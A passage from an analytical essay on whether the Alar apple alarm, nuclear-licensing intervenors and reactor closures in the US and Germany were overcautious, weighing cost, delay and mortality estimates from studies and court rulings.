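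Government officials tried to calm the public by saying that farmers had treated only 5 per cent of the 1988 crop. Within a week Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, announced it had found Alar in 55 per cent of the raw apples it tested and in three-quarters of the adult apple juice. It pointed out that the Food and Drug Administration's test could not measure Alar below 500 parts per billion. After a two-month investigation, the EPA raised its estimate to as much as 15 per cent of the crop. The Los Angeles Times' *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical* puts the earlier estimate at 4 per cent and reports that CBS was about to broadcast a figure of 32 per cent.

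These percentages do not all measure the same thing. Growers used Alar almost entirely on red apples, so it would turn up more often in a sample of red apples than in the crop as a whole. The EPA had worked out exposure from residues in food on sale, so the correction did not mean that the cancer risk was three times as high. But the correction damaged the credibility of officials who had just called NRDC's report "gravely misleading".

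The apple industry also offered false reassurance. Its public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, ran an advertisement claiming that a person would have to eat a boxcar of treated apples every day to be harmed. That argument rests on the assumption that no dose smaller than the one given to mice could hurt anyone. According to HuffPost, an industry representative publicly admitted that June that the argument was dishonest.

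### What growers lost and what the public gained

Estimates of the fall in sales vary widely. NRDC cites claims that apple purchases had fallen by as much as 60 per cent by the spring. Juice and sauce producers reported sales at least 20 per cent lower than the year before. Growers estimated that they had lost $100 million by May. The US Department of Agriculture later estimated that growers in Washington State, which produced about 60 per cent of the country's apples, had lost at least $125 million in six months. Kucewicz cites a retrospective estimate of $250 million in losses for growers and $125 million for processors.

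Part of this loss was a gain for sellers of other food, since families who gave up apples presumably spent the money there instead. Many growers still lost their homes and livelihoods, according to the Ninth Circuit, and sales fell even for varieties that farmers rarely treated with Alar.

Economists have used the fall in demand for apples to estimate what shoppers would pay to avoid Alar. In a Michigan State University dissertation, Akgüngör estimated this amount from a model of apple demand and divided it by the risk that consumers believed they were avoiding. The result was in line with what people pay to avoid other health risks, which suggests that if shoppers overreacted, it was most likely because they overestimated the danger.

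The public benefit of the alarm depends on which risk estimate is right and when Alar would have disappeared without it. The EPA planned to end its use by July 1990. By the agency's estimate, another 18 months of exposure would have caused just under one cancer per million people, or fewer than 250 in a population of about 250 million. If the alarm prevented all of these and cost $100 million to $375 million, it cost roughly $400,000 to $1.5 million per cancer prevented. By California's worst-case estimate, it would have prevented about 14 cancers, at $7 million to $27 million each. By the state's probable estimate, it would have prevented none.

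The real price could be higher or lower than these figures. Growers' losses overstate the cost to society, and the EPA's estimate may overstate the number of cancers. But CBS told its viewers that a ban could take five years, and if that was right, the benefit would be about three times as large. The calculation also leaves out the effect of eating less fruit. Families who switched from apples to oranges lost nothing, but some children probably just ate less fruit. *Pesticide Residues in Food and Cancer Risk* (2001) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of US children and adolescents ate less fruit and vegetables than recommended.

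### Withdrawal and the growers' lawsuit

The EPA proposed in May 1989 to cancel all uses of Alar on food. In June Uniroyal stopped selling it for food crops, while maintaining that it was safe, and agreed to buy back existing stocks. EPA's *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989) announced the formal cancellation. Under the agency's plan, the legal residue on apples would fall from 20 parts per million to 5, then to 1, and any detectable amount would be illegal after May 1991. The timetable was meant partly to hold imported fruit to the same limits. According to FAO, Uniroyal also told United Nations reviewers that it would withdraw registered uses on food crops from October 1989. FAO lists approved uses on fruit in countries from Canada to Romania.

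Alar remained legal on flowers. The EPA put the added lifetime risk to workers in large greenhouses at about 0.3 in a million, and estimated that losing the product would cost at least $15 million.

In November 1990 eleven Washington growers, representing about 4,700, sued CBS, NRDC and Fenton Communications for disparaging their product. District judge Nielsen dismissed the claims against NRDC and Fenton in 1992 (*Auvil v. CBS 60 Minutes*). HuffPost quotes the court as calling the report "not a polemical tract" and finding that its case on apples relied largely on Uniroyal's own studies. That is hard to reconcile with Rosen's account, in which the potency estimate came from Toth.

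CBS won in the district court in 1993 and on appeal in 1995, and the Supreme Court let the result stand. To win, the growers had to prove that particular statements in the broadcast were false. They argued that nobody had studied the effect of daminozide on people. The appeal judges replied that animal tests are a legitimate way to assess human risk and that the growers had not challenged the studies on any other ground. They also refused to judge the programme by its overall message, because a broadcast can be understood in many ways and journalists would not know what they might be liable for. The growers lost because they had not proved any statement false, and no court decided whether the estimate of one child in 4,000 was sound.

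### Which kind of error it was

Alar is better described as an overstated risk than as a scare about nothing, which is how many journalists later treated it, as Meadows complained. UDMH caused tumours in two species, and in rats it did so at doses that did little other harm. NRDC's headline figure depended on a potency ten times that found in the newer studies. With the lower potency and everything else unchanged, the estimate for an average child would have been about 24 per million instead of 240. That is still well above the EPA's threshold of 1 in a million, so NRDC could have argued for a ban without the larger number.

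Defenders of the warning cite later findings. In PBS's *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real*, EPA official Jim Aidala says that later studies confirmed the ones NRDC had relied on. The later studies confirmed that UDMH causes cancer in animals, but not that it is as potent as NRDC had assumed. The EPA also repeated in 1992 that the dietary risk in 1989 had been unreasonable. Under US pesticide law, a risk is unreasonable when it outweighs the benefits, so even a modest risk could qualify if the chemical's main use was to make apples redder and easier to harvest.

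It is harder to say whether the warning was reasonable when NRDC gave it. The scientific panel had objected in 1985 to numerical estimates from the existing animal data, which counts against NRDC. But the EPA announced its figure from the newer studies less than four weeks before *Intolerable Risk* appeared, too late for NRDC to redo a two-year project. NRDC could still have told the public that newer evidence pointed to a lower risk.

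There is little sign that the ban itself was overcautious. Wiles, Cook and colleagues (1999) wrote in *How 'Bout Them Apples?* that apple production continued "without a blip" once Alar was gone. They were campaigners who admired NRDC, but the losses that growers reported came from the boycott, not from doing without the chemical.

The claims of certainty are the least defensible part of the alarm. One speaker on *60 Minutes* said that the EPA knew Alar was "going to cause cancer for thousands of children over their lifetime". The agency had estimated the risk by extrapolating from mice, but nobody could test that extrapolation at the doses children received, so the agency did not know that Alar would give any child cancer.

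## Whether opponents in licensing hearings raised the cost of US reactors

Apple growers lost customers because of the Alar alarm. Opponents of nuclear power are instead accused of making the plants too expensive to build.

A US company needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to start it up. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued both until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. Agency staff reviewed each plant's safety and, from the early 1970s, its effects on the environment. An independent advisory committee also reviewed safety, and a licensing board then held a public hearing. Intervenors could present evidence there and appeal against the result, first within the agency and then in court.

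The claim that opponents raised the cost of reactors holds only if their objections lengthened the review. The delay must then have added interest, or the objections must have led to a new rule that forced the company to redesign the plant or rebuild part of it. These added costs must also have been large compared with everything else that raised the cost per kilowatt.

### What a year's delay costs

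Utilities start paying interest on construction spending long before a plant earns anything. Suppose a reactor costs $1 billion before interest, the utility borrows at 10 per cent, and a dispute halts the project for a year.

| When the delay comes | Already spent | Extra interest | Share of plant's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the construction permit | $50 million | $5 million | 0.5% |
| Halfway through construction | $500 million | $50 million | 5% |
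| Plant finished, awaiting its operating licence | $1,000 million | $100 million | 10% |

A delay at the end costs 20 times as much as the same delay at the beginning. Part of the interest only compensates lenders for inflation, so if prices rise by 6 per cent a year, the real cost in the last row is about $38 million.

A company that needs the electricity must also buy it elsewhere in the meantime. The economist Linda Cohen (1979), in *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that, counting both items, a month's delay in getting a construction permit cost $3.6 million, about a third of 1 per cent of the plant's cost. Estimates in other studies were more than twice that share, but a RAND Corporation report concluded that permit time probably had no significant effect on cost.

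A plant's overnight cost is what it would cost if the company could build it instantly, so it excludes interest. When overnight costs rise, builders must have used more materials, labour or engineering, or paid more for them. The measure therefore helps to separate the cost of waiting from the cost of redesign and rework.

### What happened to the objections

Cohen examined the licensing records of 116 reactors for which utilities applied between 1966 and 1974. Of the 92 construction permit cases that ended before 1977, 82 per cent were contested, and a third involved well-funded opponents. Participating fully cost hundreds of thousands of dollars for lawyers and expert witnesses. Licensing boards also discarded many objections at the start. The Carolina Environmental Study Group listed 223 objections to one plant and was allowed to argue roughly a dozen of them.

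Cohen sorted the objections by subject, recorded what the boards did with them, and estimated how much longer a case took when opponents raised each subject. Cohen compared applications from the same year so that a general slowdown would not distort the estimates.

| Subject of the objection | Cases | Rejected or set aside | Extra months (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, such as failure of emergency cooling | 18 | 18 | 11.2 (3.5) |
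| Quality control, evacuation and security | 14 | 14 | 7.1 (3.2) |
| Adequacy of the environmental review | 25 | 21 or 23 | 6.4 (3.4) |
| Radiation and safety in normal operation | 24 | 20 | 0.5 (3.3) |
| Direct environmental effects, such as warm water | 22 | 14 | −2.2 (2.9) |
| Conduct of the hearing | 40 | 21 | −3.7 (2.9) |

Cohen's individual entries for the environmental review add up to 23 failures, although the printed subtotal is 21. Andrew Benson's *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (2022) uses the higher number, which means that 89 of the 103 substantive objections failed. Only four won a major concession, and in two of those cases the utility had to install cooling towers.

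Cases with procedural objections did not take longer than others, even though nearly every well-funded opponent raised some. This suggests that intervenors did not delay plants mainly through legal manoeuvres. The longest delays occurred in cases with objections about accidents. The boards rejected all of these objections, ruling that they challenged the agency's general regulations, which a hearing on a single plant could not change.

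Cohen's explanation is that the regulators themselves were unsure how safe the reactors were. Boards could have excluded accident questions from the outset, but they allowed them, and the staff reviewed the plants more carefully as a result. This explanation is consistent with the pattern but unproven. Opponents may have raised accidents most often at plants with an awkward site or design, and those plants would have taken longer to approve anyway. The 6.4-month figure for environmental reviews is also uncertain, because it is less than twice its standard error.

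Some slow cases had little to do with intervenors. Nobody contested Forked River in New Jersey, but its permit took 37 months, including 26 to assemble a licensing board. Limerick in Pennsylvania took 51 months, mainly because the plant needed a river commission's approval for its cooling water.

No private group contested the Hartsville plant in Tennessee, but the government's chief auditor found about seven months of unnecessary delay there. Much of it was due to slow officials, who took 33 days, for example, to publish a short notice. But opponents' court victories could also delay plants they had not contested. About three months of the delay at Hartsville followed from rulings that intervenors had won in other cases and that the Supreme Court reversed in 1978.

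Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979), extended the analysis from delay to cost, using a slightly different model. Each extra month before the construction permit was associated with a cost about 0.8 per cent higher. A well-funded intervenor was associated with an average delay of about 12 months, which implies a plant roughly 10 per cent more expensive. For an objection about accidents, the figures were 18 months and 16 per cent.

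These are probably the most direct estimates of how much intervenors added to reactor costs, but they are rough. Utilities had finished only about a third of the reactors, so most of the costs were the companies' own forecasts, which had a poor record. Given the margin of error, the monthly figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.7 per cent, so the 10 per cent could be as low as 1 or as high as 22.

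The extra money was not necessarily wasted. Cohen points out that the delays came with closer study of safety and the environment, so judging the opponents requires putting a value on that study. Opponents also sometimes understood the business better than the company did. At Nine Mile Point in New York State, they argued that energy conservation might make a second reactor unnecessary. The board approved the reactor, but the utility soon postponed it for a year because demand had fallen.

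### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

Intervenors had much more influence when they changed a general rule than when they fought a single plant. In 1971 local opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland persuaded a federal appeals court that the AEC was not complying with the new National Environmental Policy Act. The AEC had been relying on reports from the utility and reviews by other agencies, but the judges held that it had to prepare its own environmental impact statement for each plant and consider environmental effects other than radiation.

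Both Calvert Cliffs reactors eventually received their licences. But the AEC now had to review plants at every stage, including some that were already running, and by one account reactor licensing stopped for 18 months.

Benson measured the ruling's effect on how long construction permit reviews took. Reviews that ended before the ruling took 14 months on average, those under way at the time took 40, and those that began afterwards took 33. The increase was even larger for operating licences, which took 21 months before the ruling, 46 if the review was under way at the time, and 82 if it began later.

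The ruling cannot explain all of this. Reviews had already become longer in the late 1960s, as Benson notes, and the AEC's caseload rose suddenly in the early 1970s. The delay in operating licences kept growing well after the agency had learned to write impact statements. The residents who sued also share responsibility for the ruling with Congress, which passed the law, the judges who interpreted it, and the AEC's commissioners, who decided not to appeal.

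The ruling's effect on construction costs is harder to measure. The Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power and wants lighter regulation, estimates in *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that reactors completed under the new rules took over two years longer and cost about 25 per cent more than earlier ones. This estimate compares reactors before and after the ruling, so it also includes the effects of anything else that changed in those years.

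One of those other changes was a new standard for emergency core cooling, the system that keeps a reactor from melting if it loses its normal coolant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of outside critics, had attacked the existing standard, and in 1972 the AEC opened hearings that lasted about a year and a half. Participants submitted more than 20,000 pages of testimony. The AEC then took the rare step of applying its new standard to reactors it had already licensed. Consolidated Edison shut down its Indian Point 1 reactor in New York rather than pay for the equipment needed to comply.

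Outside critics clearly helped raise the cost of US reactors. They may still have been right, since engineers inside the Atomic Energy Commission had similar doubts about emergency cooling and accused the agency of suppressing those doubts.

### State intervention and reactor safety

State governments also intervened, mostly at the operating licence stage. Benson counted the documents each state filed in cases about reactors in its own territory. An increase of one standard deviation in these filings was associated with an operating licence review about 9 per cent longer. This result is borderline statistically significant, though the link is stronger among later reactors. County filings had no clear link to the length of the review.

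Benson says the method cannot establish cause. Filings may lengthen reviews, but long reviews may also produce filings, because they give a state more time to submit documents. Construction problems can also look like slow licensing, because utilities applied for an operating licence while they were still building and the agency did not issue it until the plant was complete. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, construction stopped after the utility had applied for its operating licences. The reviews there were among the longest, although the state had filed hardly anything.

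Benson also checked whether longer reviews led to safer reactors. Among 115 reactors between 1984 and 2020, a review that was 1 per cent longer went with 0.4 per cent fewer incidents reported to the NRC. Operating licence reviews became nearly four times as long after Calvert Cliffs, and for a change of that size the formula gives 42 per cent fewer incidents:

3.9<sup>−0.4</sup> = 0.58, or 58 per cent of the earlier rate

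The relationship held when Benson allowed for the reactor's age, its builders' experience, and the cost and duration of construction, but it is still a correlation. Most of the incidents were minor, such as an unplanned shutdown or a backup system that failed when needed, so the result does not show that long reviews prevented serious accidents.

Neither state participation itself nor the length of the construction permit review was linked to safety. The finding therefore offers some support for thorough regulators, but very little for the states that intervened.

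### Why regulation and intervenors are different causes

The NRC would have written many of its rules without the intervenors, although strict regulation is often attributed to them in arguments about nuclear costs. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama led the agency to order better fire protection, at about $1 million per plant. One staff member told Cohen that reviews had become more complex because "we know more about what can go wrong". By 1978 the agency had required design changes in every application for a construction permit, whether or not anyone had objected to the plant. The largest set of new requirements followed the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

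A new rule is most expensive when it arrives during construction, because engineers have to redraw plans, suppliers have to requalify parts, and crews may have to tear out finished work while others wait. US utilities made this worse by often starting to build before the design was complete. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a count cited in Roger Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026). This somewhat exaggerates how much the rules changed, because the AEC only began issuing such guides in late 1970, and many of the early ones may have explained rules that already existed.

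*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed account of where the money went. Among 107 US reactors, overnight cost more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, whereas in most industries costs fall with experience. Mixing different designs does not explain the increase, because the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four most common standard designs and among the cheapest in the fourth.

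They then broke down the increase in the cost of one standard design between 1976 and 1987, and found that indirect costs accounted for 72 per cent of it. These cover engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and other support for construction, rather than the materials, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself.

Regulation does not account for the whole 72 per cent. A government database from 1988 lists new safety rules and the constant redesign that followed among the causes of the rise, along with designs that were not ready in time, managers preoccupied with inspections, and poor morale. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

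The researchers could examine the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, in more detail. Its direct construction cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 per cent of the increase to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on the site. Roughly another 30 per cent came from research and redesign, some of which also served safety. Most of the rest came from a decline in productivity with no direct link to safety rules. In a survey at six plants, for example, missing materials and tools accounted for 27 per cent of workers' lost time.

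This breakdown does not include intervenors. They could have affected it only indirectly, by persuading regulators or judges to change the rules, as they did at Calvert Cliffs and over emergency cooling.

### The comparison with other countries

If something specific to the United States made reactors expensive, costs should have followed a different pattern elsewhere. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Pielke summarises the results for four of the countries, in 2010 dollars.

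| Country | Overnight cost per kilowatt | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 in the 1960s, up to nearly $11,000 after Three Mile Island | 40 to 60 months, later often 150 to 200 |
| France | Modest rises within a series, larger ones with each new design | 65 to 90 months for the main early series |
| Japan | $1,300 to $2,400 in the 1970s, then $2,200 to $5,700 | About 48 months |
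| South Korea | About $3,500 for the first reactor, $1,690 at the lowest, then up to $2,061 | 50 to 58 months, later 72 to 79 |

US reactors that were under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and finished afterwards took 2.2 times as long to build as earlier ones. Their median overnight cost, which excludes interest, was 2.8 times as high, so delay alone cannot account for an increase of this size. Cohen estimated that a well-funded intervenor would add 10 per cent to the cost.

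Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, reject much of this comparison. They argue that a study of construction costs cannot leave out interest, because slow construction and expensive borrowing are much of what makes reactors risky to finance. They calculate that the French figures omit about €33 billion of a €106 billion total. The South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility, and no independent body had audited them. They say that outside South Korea, costs rose almost everywhere from the 1970s onwards.

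Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics had confused several things, including the trend in actual costs and the gap between a plant's estimated and final cost. The reply is partly persuasive, since a reactor can go far over budget in a country where average costs are steady, but it does not remove the doubts about the French and South Korean data. Both sides accept that US costs rose steeply, but they disagree over how unusual the rise was.

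Even perfect data would not isolate the effect of intervenors. US opponents had unusually good access to hearings and courts, but the US industry was also unusual in other ways. Many separate utilities bought reactors from four competing manufacturers, whereas a single state-owned company built most of France's reactors in long runs of the same design. French costs still rose with each new design, which suggests that costs can escalate without adversarial hearings.

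In the United States, too, reactors can be expensive without opponents in licensing hearings raising the cost. The two newest US reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion together. According to Pielke, the Department of Energy traced the cost overruns to faulty components, late deliveries, incomplete engineering and an inexperienced workforce.

The evidence partly supports the complaint. Intervenors probably delayed the plants they contested by some months and raised their cost by a modest percentage. They probably added more to the industry's costs through a few successful challenges to general rules, but they were not the main reason reactors came to cost several times as much.

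### Shoreham

The main exception is Shoreham, a reactor on Long Island that opponents stopped after the Long Island Lighting Company had finished building it. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required a workable emergency plan for the surrounding area before a reactor could run at full power. Suffolk County and New York State refused to take part in one, arguing that people could not get off Long Island in time. Benson describes such refusals as a tactic that several states used in the 1980s to block operating licences.

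The NRC finally licensed Shoreham for full power in 1989. By then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for a nominal price. The plant had cost more than $5 billion and never supplied electricity commercially. At the 10 per cent interest rate used earlier, each idle year of a $5 billion plant adds $500 million in interest.

Shoreham shows that delay at the last stage can be powerful, but few opponents could have repeated it. Local governments had something close to a veto under the NRC's rules because they could withhold an emergency plan, which a citizens' group with the same objection could not do. Intense opposition by a state was not always enough either. States filed exceptional numbers of documents against Seabrook in New Hampshire and Diablo Canyon in California, but reactors at both plants began operating.

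It is also unclear whether the opponents were wrong. Evacuating a long, crowded island is difficult, and since the plant never ran, no accident could test their argument. Calling the closure overcautious requires comparing the expected harm from an accident with what the public gave up, which was the value of the electricity Shoreham would have produced, less the cost of running and eventually dismantling it. The $5 billion doesn't count toward that loss because the company had already spent it and could not recover it.

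### The current dispute over licensing

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to license reactors faster. The agency has since revised much of its procedure. In July 2026 it proposed a 553-page overhaul that Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls possibly the most consequential in a generation. In October it completed a rule that lets developers support an application with results from demonstration reactors authorised by the Energy Department or the War Department.

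The change that most affects intervenors also came in October. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the NRC now aims to finish most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months. A hearing will start soon after the board admits an objection, rather than after the staff complete their technical review. The rule leaves the safety standards for a licence unchanged, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that it preserves public participation.

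In November the NRC also narrowed the work of its independent safety committee to new technologies and the issues that matter most for safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

Supporters of reform want to change more than the timetable. The Breakthrough Institute argues that the main expense is the reactors themselves, which designers have made ever more complex to prevent radiation doses too small to have any observable effect. The NRC assumes, much as the Environmental Protection Agency did for Alar, that harm is proportional to dose even at very low doses. That may be correct, since an effect can exist without being observable. But regulators can still estimate how much harm a small dose would do and refuse to require more spending than preventing it is worth. Pielke proposes a narrower reform, under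 which the NRC could change a design during construction only if it found a substantial hazard.

Opponents of the order, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, say it weakens the NRC's independence and makes a serious accident more likely. The historical studies give them some support. Cohen warned in 1979 that streamlining could threaten safety, because the slowest reviews reflected real uncertainty about accidents. Benson also found that longer reviews were associated with fewer incidents, though the link may not be causal.

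The new hearing schedule is easier to defend than a fixed deadline for the safety review. If the staff need 18 months and a hearing takes 12, holding the hearing during the review could cut the total from 30 months to 18 without giving the staff less time. But intervenors will have to argue parts of their case before they have seen the staff's conclusions.

The savings may also be smaller than supporters hope. In the 1970s manufacturers offered utilities a standardised plant that was supposed to pass through licensing quickly, but Cohen found that it took about as long as the others. Doubt about whether the safety standards were adequate held up licensing then, and a faster hearing does not settle that doubt. Many of today's applicants propose designs that no company has operated commercially, so the NRC has less experience to draw on than it had with the reactors of the 1970s.

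## What replaced the nuclear plants that were cancelled or closed

Opponents of nuclear power are accused of making reactors expensive, but a graver accusation is that coal plants ran in place of the reactors they stopped, and that the smoke killed people. The harm depends on what replaced the nuclear electricity. Building wind farms or using less power harms hardly anyone, but running a coal plant for longer hours exposes people downwind to more soot and releases more carbon dioxide.

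The basic calculation is a multiplication:

electricity lost × extra deaths per unit of electricity lost = extra deaths

A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time generates about 7.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Germany's nuclear phase-out offers a way to estimate the deaths caused by replacing that electricity. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated that the country lost 53.2 TWh of nuclear electricity a year after it began closing reactors in 2011, and that replacing it caused about 1,100 deaths and 36.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. That is about 21 deaths and 0.7 million tonnes for each TWh lost. Their figures for hard coal alone imply about 31 deaths and 0.9 million tonnes per TWh.

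| What replaces a one-gigawatt reactor | Extra deaths a year | Extra carbon dioxide a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hard coal | About 240 | 7.1 million tonnes |
| The German mix of 2011–2017 | About 160 | 5.4 million tonnes |
| Gas | Far fewer than with coal | About 3.2 million tonnes |
| Wind, solar or lower demand | Close to none | Close to none |

The gas row assumes a plant that turns half the energy in its fuel into electricity. Death rates also vary from place to place, since a coal plant with good filters in a sparsely populated region kills fewer people than an old one beside a city.

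Closing a reactor and cancelling one can cause the same pollution, but their costs differ. Closing a finished reactor early gives up cheap electricity, since running one costs about $10 per megawatt-hour in Germany. Cancelling one before construction frees $6 billion to $12 billion for the utility to spend on something else, at the North American and European prices in Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016).

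### Germany after Fukushima

Campaigners' influence is easier to see in Germany than in the United States. Protesters gathered at German nuclear sites from the 1970s, and more Germans turned against nuclear power after the 1986 Chernobyl explosion spread fallout over much of the country. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated a plan to close the existing ones by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later postponed the last closures into the 2030s. After reactors melted down at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011, an estimated 250,000 people protested across Germany, and within about two months the government had returned to the 2022 deadline. Eight of the 17 reactors closed at once, and the last three closed in April 2023.

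Coal helped replace Germany's closed reactors, even though coal plants generated about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010. Renewable capacity more than doubled in those years, and the new wind and solar farms would have displaced coal if the reactors had kept running.

Jarvis and colleagues estimated this counterfactual with a machine-learning model, using hourly data on electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants' output. The model predicted how much each plant would generate in every hour from 2010 to 2017, with and without the closures. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the phase-out. Hourly output for individual plants was available only from 2015, so the model inferred it for earlier years.

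On this estimate, hard coal plants generated an extra 28.5 TWh a year, 32 per cent more than they otherwise would have. Gas plants added 8.3 TWh and net imports 10.2 TWh. Lignite, a dirtier form of coal, probably supplied most of the rest. The carbon dioxide total covers only fuel burned in Germany, so it excludes emissions from the foreign plants that generated the imports.

The working paper estimated the cost at $12.2 billion a year. Deaths from air pollution accounted for $8.7 billion, with each life valued at $7.9 million. Climate damage added $1.8 billion, higher running costs $1.6 billion and illness $0.2 billion. Germany saved about $0.2 billion a year through lower accident risk and less waste storage.

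Opponents of nuclear power would dispute that last figure, so Jarvis and colleagues also calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the closures to pay off. They assumed the reactors would otherwise have run ten years longer, until 2032, which brings the total cost to about $250 billion over 21 years. The highest estimate they cite for the cost of Fukushima is about $750 billion. The phase-out would therefore break even if it removed a one-in-three chance of a Fukushima-scale accident in Germany.

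The real chance was much lower. One study found a 50 per cent chance of an accident on that scale somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors, so if every reactor carried the same risk, its chance of such an accident over 21 years was at most about 1 per cent.

In the journal version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the cost lower, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The switch from dollars to euros explains little of the drop. Assumptions about deaths probably explain more of it, because deaths account for most of the total. In the working paper, valuing a life at $3 million instead of $7.9 million cut the annual cost to $6.4 billion. A second method, based on air pollution monitors near the power plants, put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion instead of $8.7 billion. Combining that method with the lower value of life would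 give a total of about $5 billion, well inside the published range. These calculations don't establish which assumptions the three economists changed.

Even €3 billion a year would require roughly a one-in-ten chance of a Fukushima-sized accident to justify the closures.

The phase-out may have hastened the building of wind and solar farms, which would count in its favour. After the decision, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 per cent. When the working paper credited the phase-out with an extra 30 TWh of renewable electricity a year by 2017, the estimated annual cost fell only to $10.4 billion, because coal and gas still replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

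Other estimates of the damage differ widely. In *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) estimate a total of 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of avoidable carbon dioxide emissions. At the rate in the earlier working paper, Germany would have passed both totals by the end of 2017. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, gives much higher totals of 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes by March 2026. WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power. Its figures also include the reactors that closed after 2017, but those closures are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

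Closing working reactors while coal plants kept running looks like overcaution on any of these figures. Evidence for this was available at the time. A National Research Council study from 2010, the year before Fukushima, cited by Scientific American, found that replacing all 104 US reactors with coal plants would have caused thousands more premature deaths a year. In 2015, 81 per cent of German residents still supported the phase-out.

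However, German campaigners share responsibility with ministers. The campaigners had won a closure plan by 2000, but Merkel's government partly reversed it and restored the early deadline only after the Fukushima accident. Ministers then chose to close reactors before coal plants.

### The reactors missing since Chernobyl

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, attempted a far larger calculation, covering all the reactors that the world might have built if Chernobyl had not exploded. Their paper is marked preliminary. They compared the growth in the number of reactors before and after 1986 in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. Average growth fell by 0.301 reactors per country per year, which they multiplied up:

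0.301 × 34 countries × 38 years = 389 reactors

To estimate the years of life lost for each missing plant, they used satellite measurements of particles in the air from 2001 onwards. When a nuclear plant started up, particle levels in the nearest city fell by about a fifth. They converted this drop into a change in fine-particle pollution and then in life expectancy, and estimated that each plant saved an average of 816,058 years of life. For the 389 missing plants worldwide, that comes to about 318 million life-years lost. For the United States, they extended the pre-Chernobyl trend, found 173 missing reactors, and calculated a loss of 141 million life-years.

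The weakest part of the US figure is the assumption that the growth trend would have continued. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of 1978, so the ones that opened in the mid-1980s were the last of an old backlog. Growth would have ended when the backlog ran out, even without Chernobyl. Adding 173 reactors would also have nearly tripled the country's 1985 total of 90.

The worldwide figure has a similar problem. According to Scientific American, about 20 reactors a year came online in the 15 years before Chernobyl, but five years after it the rate had fallen to four a year. Reactors take five years or more to build, so most of those due to open around 1990 would have been started before the accident. Chernobyl could have delayed or stopped some of them, but it cannot explain why utilities had not already started others.

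The total may also count some of the benefit more than once, because it seems to multiply the number of reactors (389) by the life-years for a whole plant (816,058), and a plant often has several reactors.

A comparison with Germany suggests that the value per plant, 816,058 life-years, is also too high. At the German rate, replacing a one-gigawatt reactor for 40 years would cause about 6,400 deaths, so each victim would have to lose more than 120 years of life to reach that total. If the plant had two such reactors, each victim would have to lose about 60 years, which is still implausible. Coal plants elsewhere may be dirtier or closer to large cities, but they would have to be many times worse to explain the difference.

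Makarin and colleagues write that their estimate "should not be interpreted literally", and they do not subtract the accidents that more reactors might have caused. Their work supports the claim that building nuclear plants more slowly led to dirtier air, but it is a poor guide to how many people died.

They also found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates because they built so few new ones. After Chernobyl, reactors in democracies became nearly four years older on average, relative to those in other countries. Older designs have more accidents, so opposition to new plants may have made the existing fleet more dangerous.

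### Fossil-fuel money

The same study offers evidence that rival industries made use of the Chernobyl accident. Makarin and colleagues matched campaign donations from fossil-fuel companies to votes on nuclear bills in the US Congress between 1979 and 2014. After Chernobyl, but not before, members voted against nuclear power more often when they received more of this money. The change was concentrated in close votes. Fossil-fuel companies' donations also rose by about 40 per cent relative to those of other firms in the election cycle of the accident, although the margin of error is wide.

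Newspapers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising before the accident printed more anti-nuclear articles after it. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions began giving many more speeches against nuclear power, while those sponsored by other unions did not.

Donations can follow a politician's opinions as well as change them, and nobody has estimated how many reactors these votes and speeches prevented. The pattern still matters for judging outside critics because some of the opposition attributed to environmentalists came from companies and unions in the coal and oil industries. The two groups also sometimes overlapped. Makarin and colleagues report that the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield gave $200,000 to Friends of the Earth, an anti-nuclear environmental group, in 1970, though this does not show that the money shaped the group's views.

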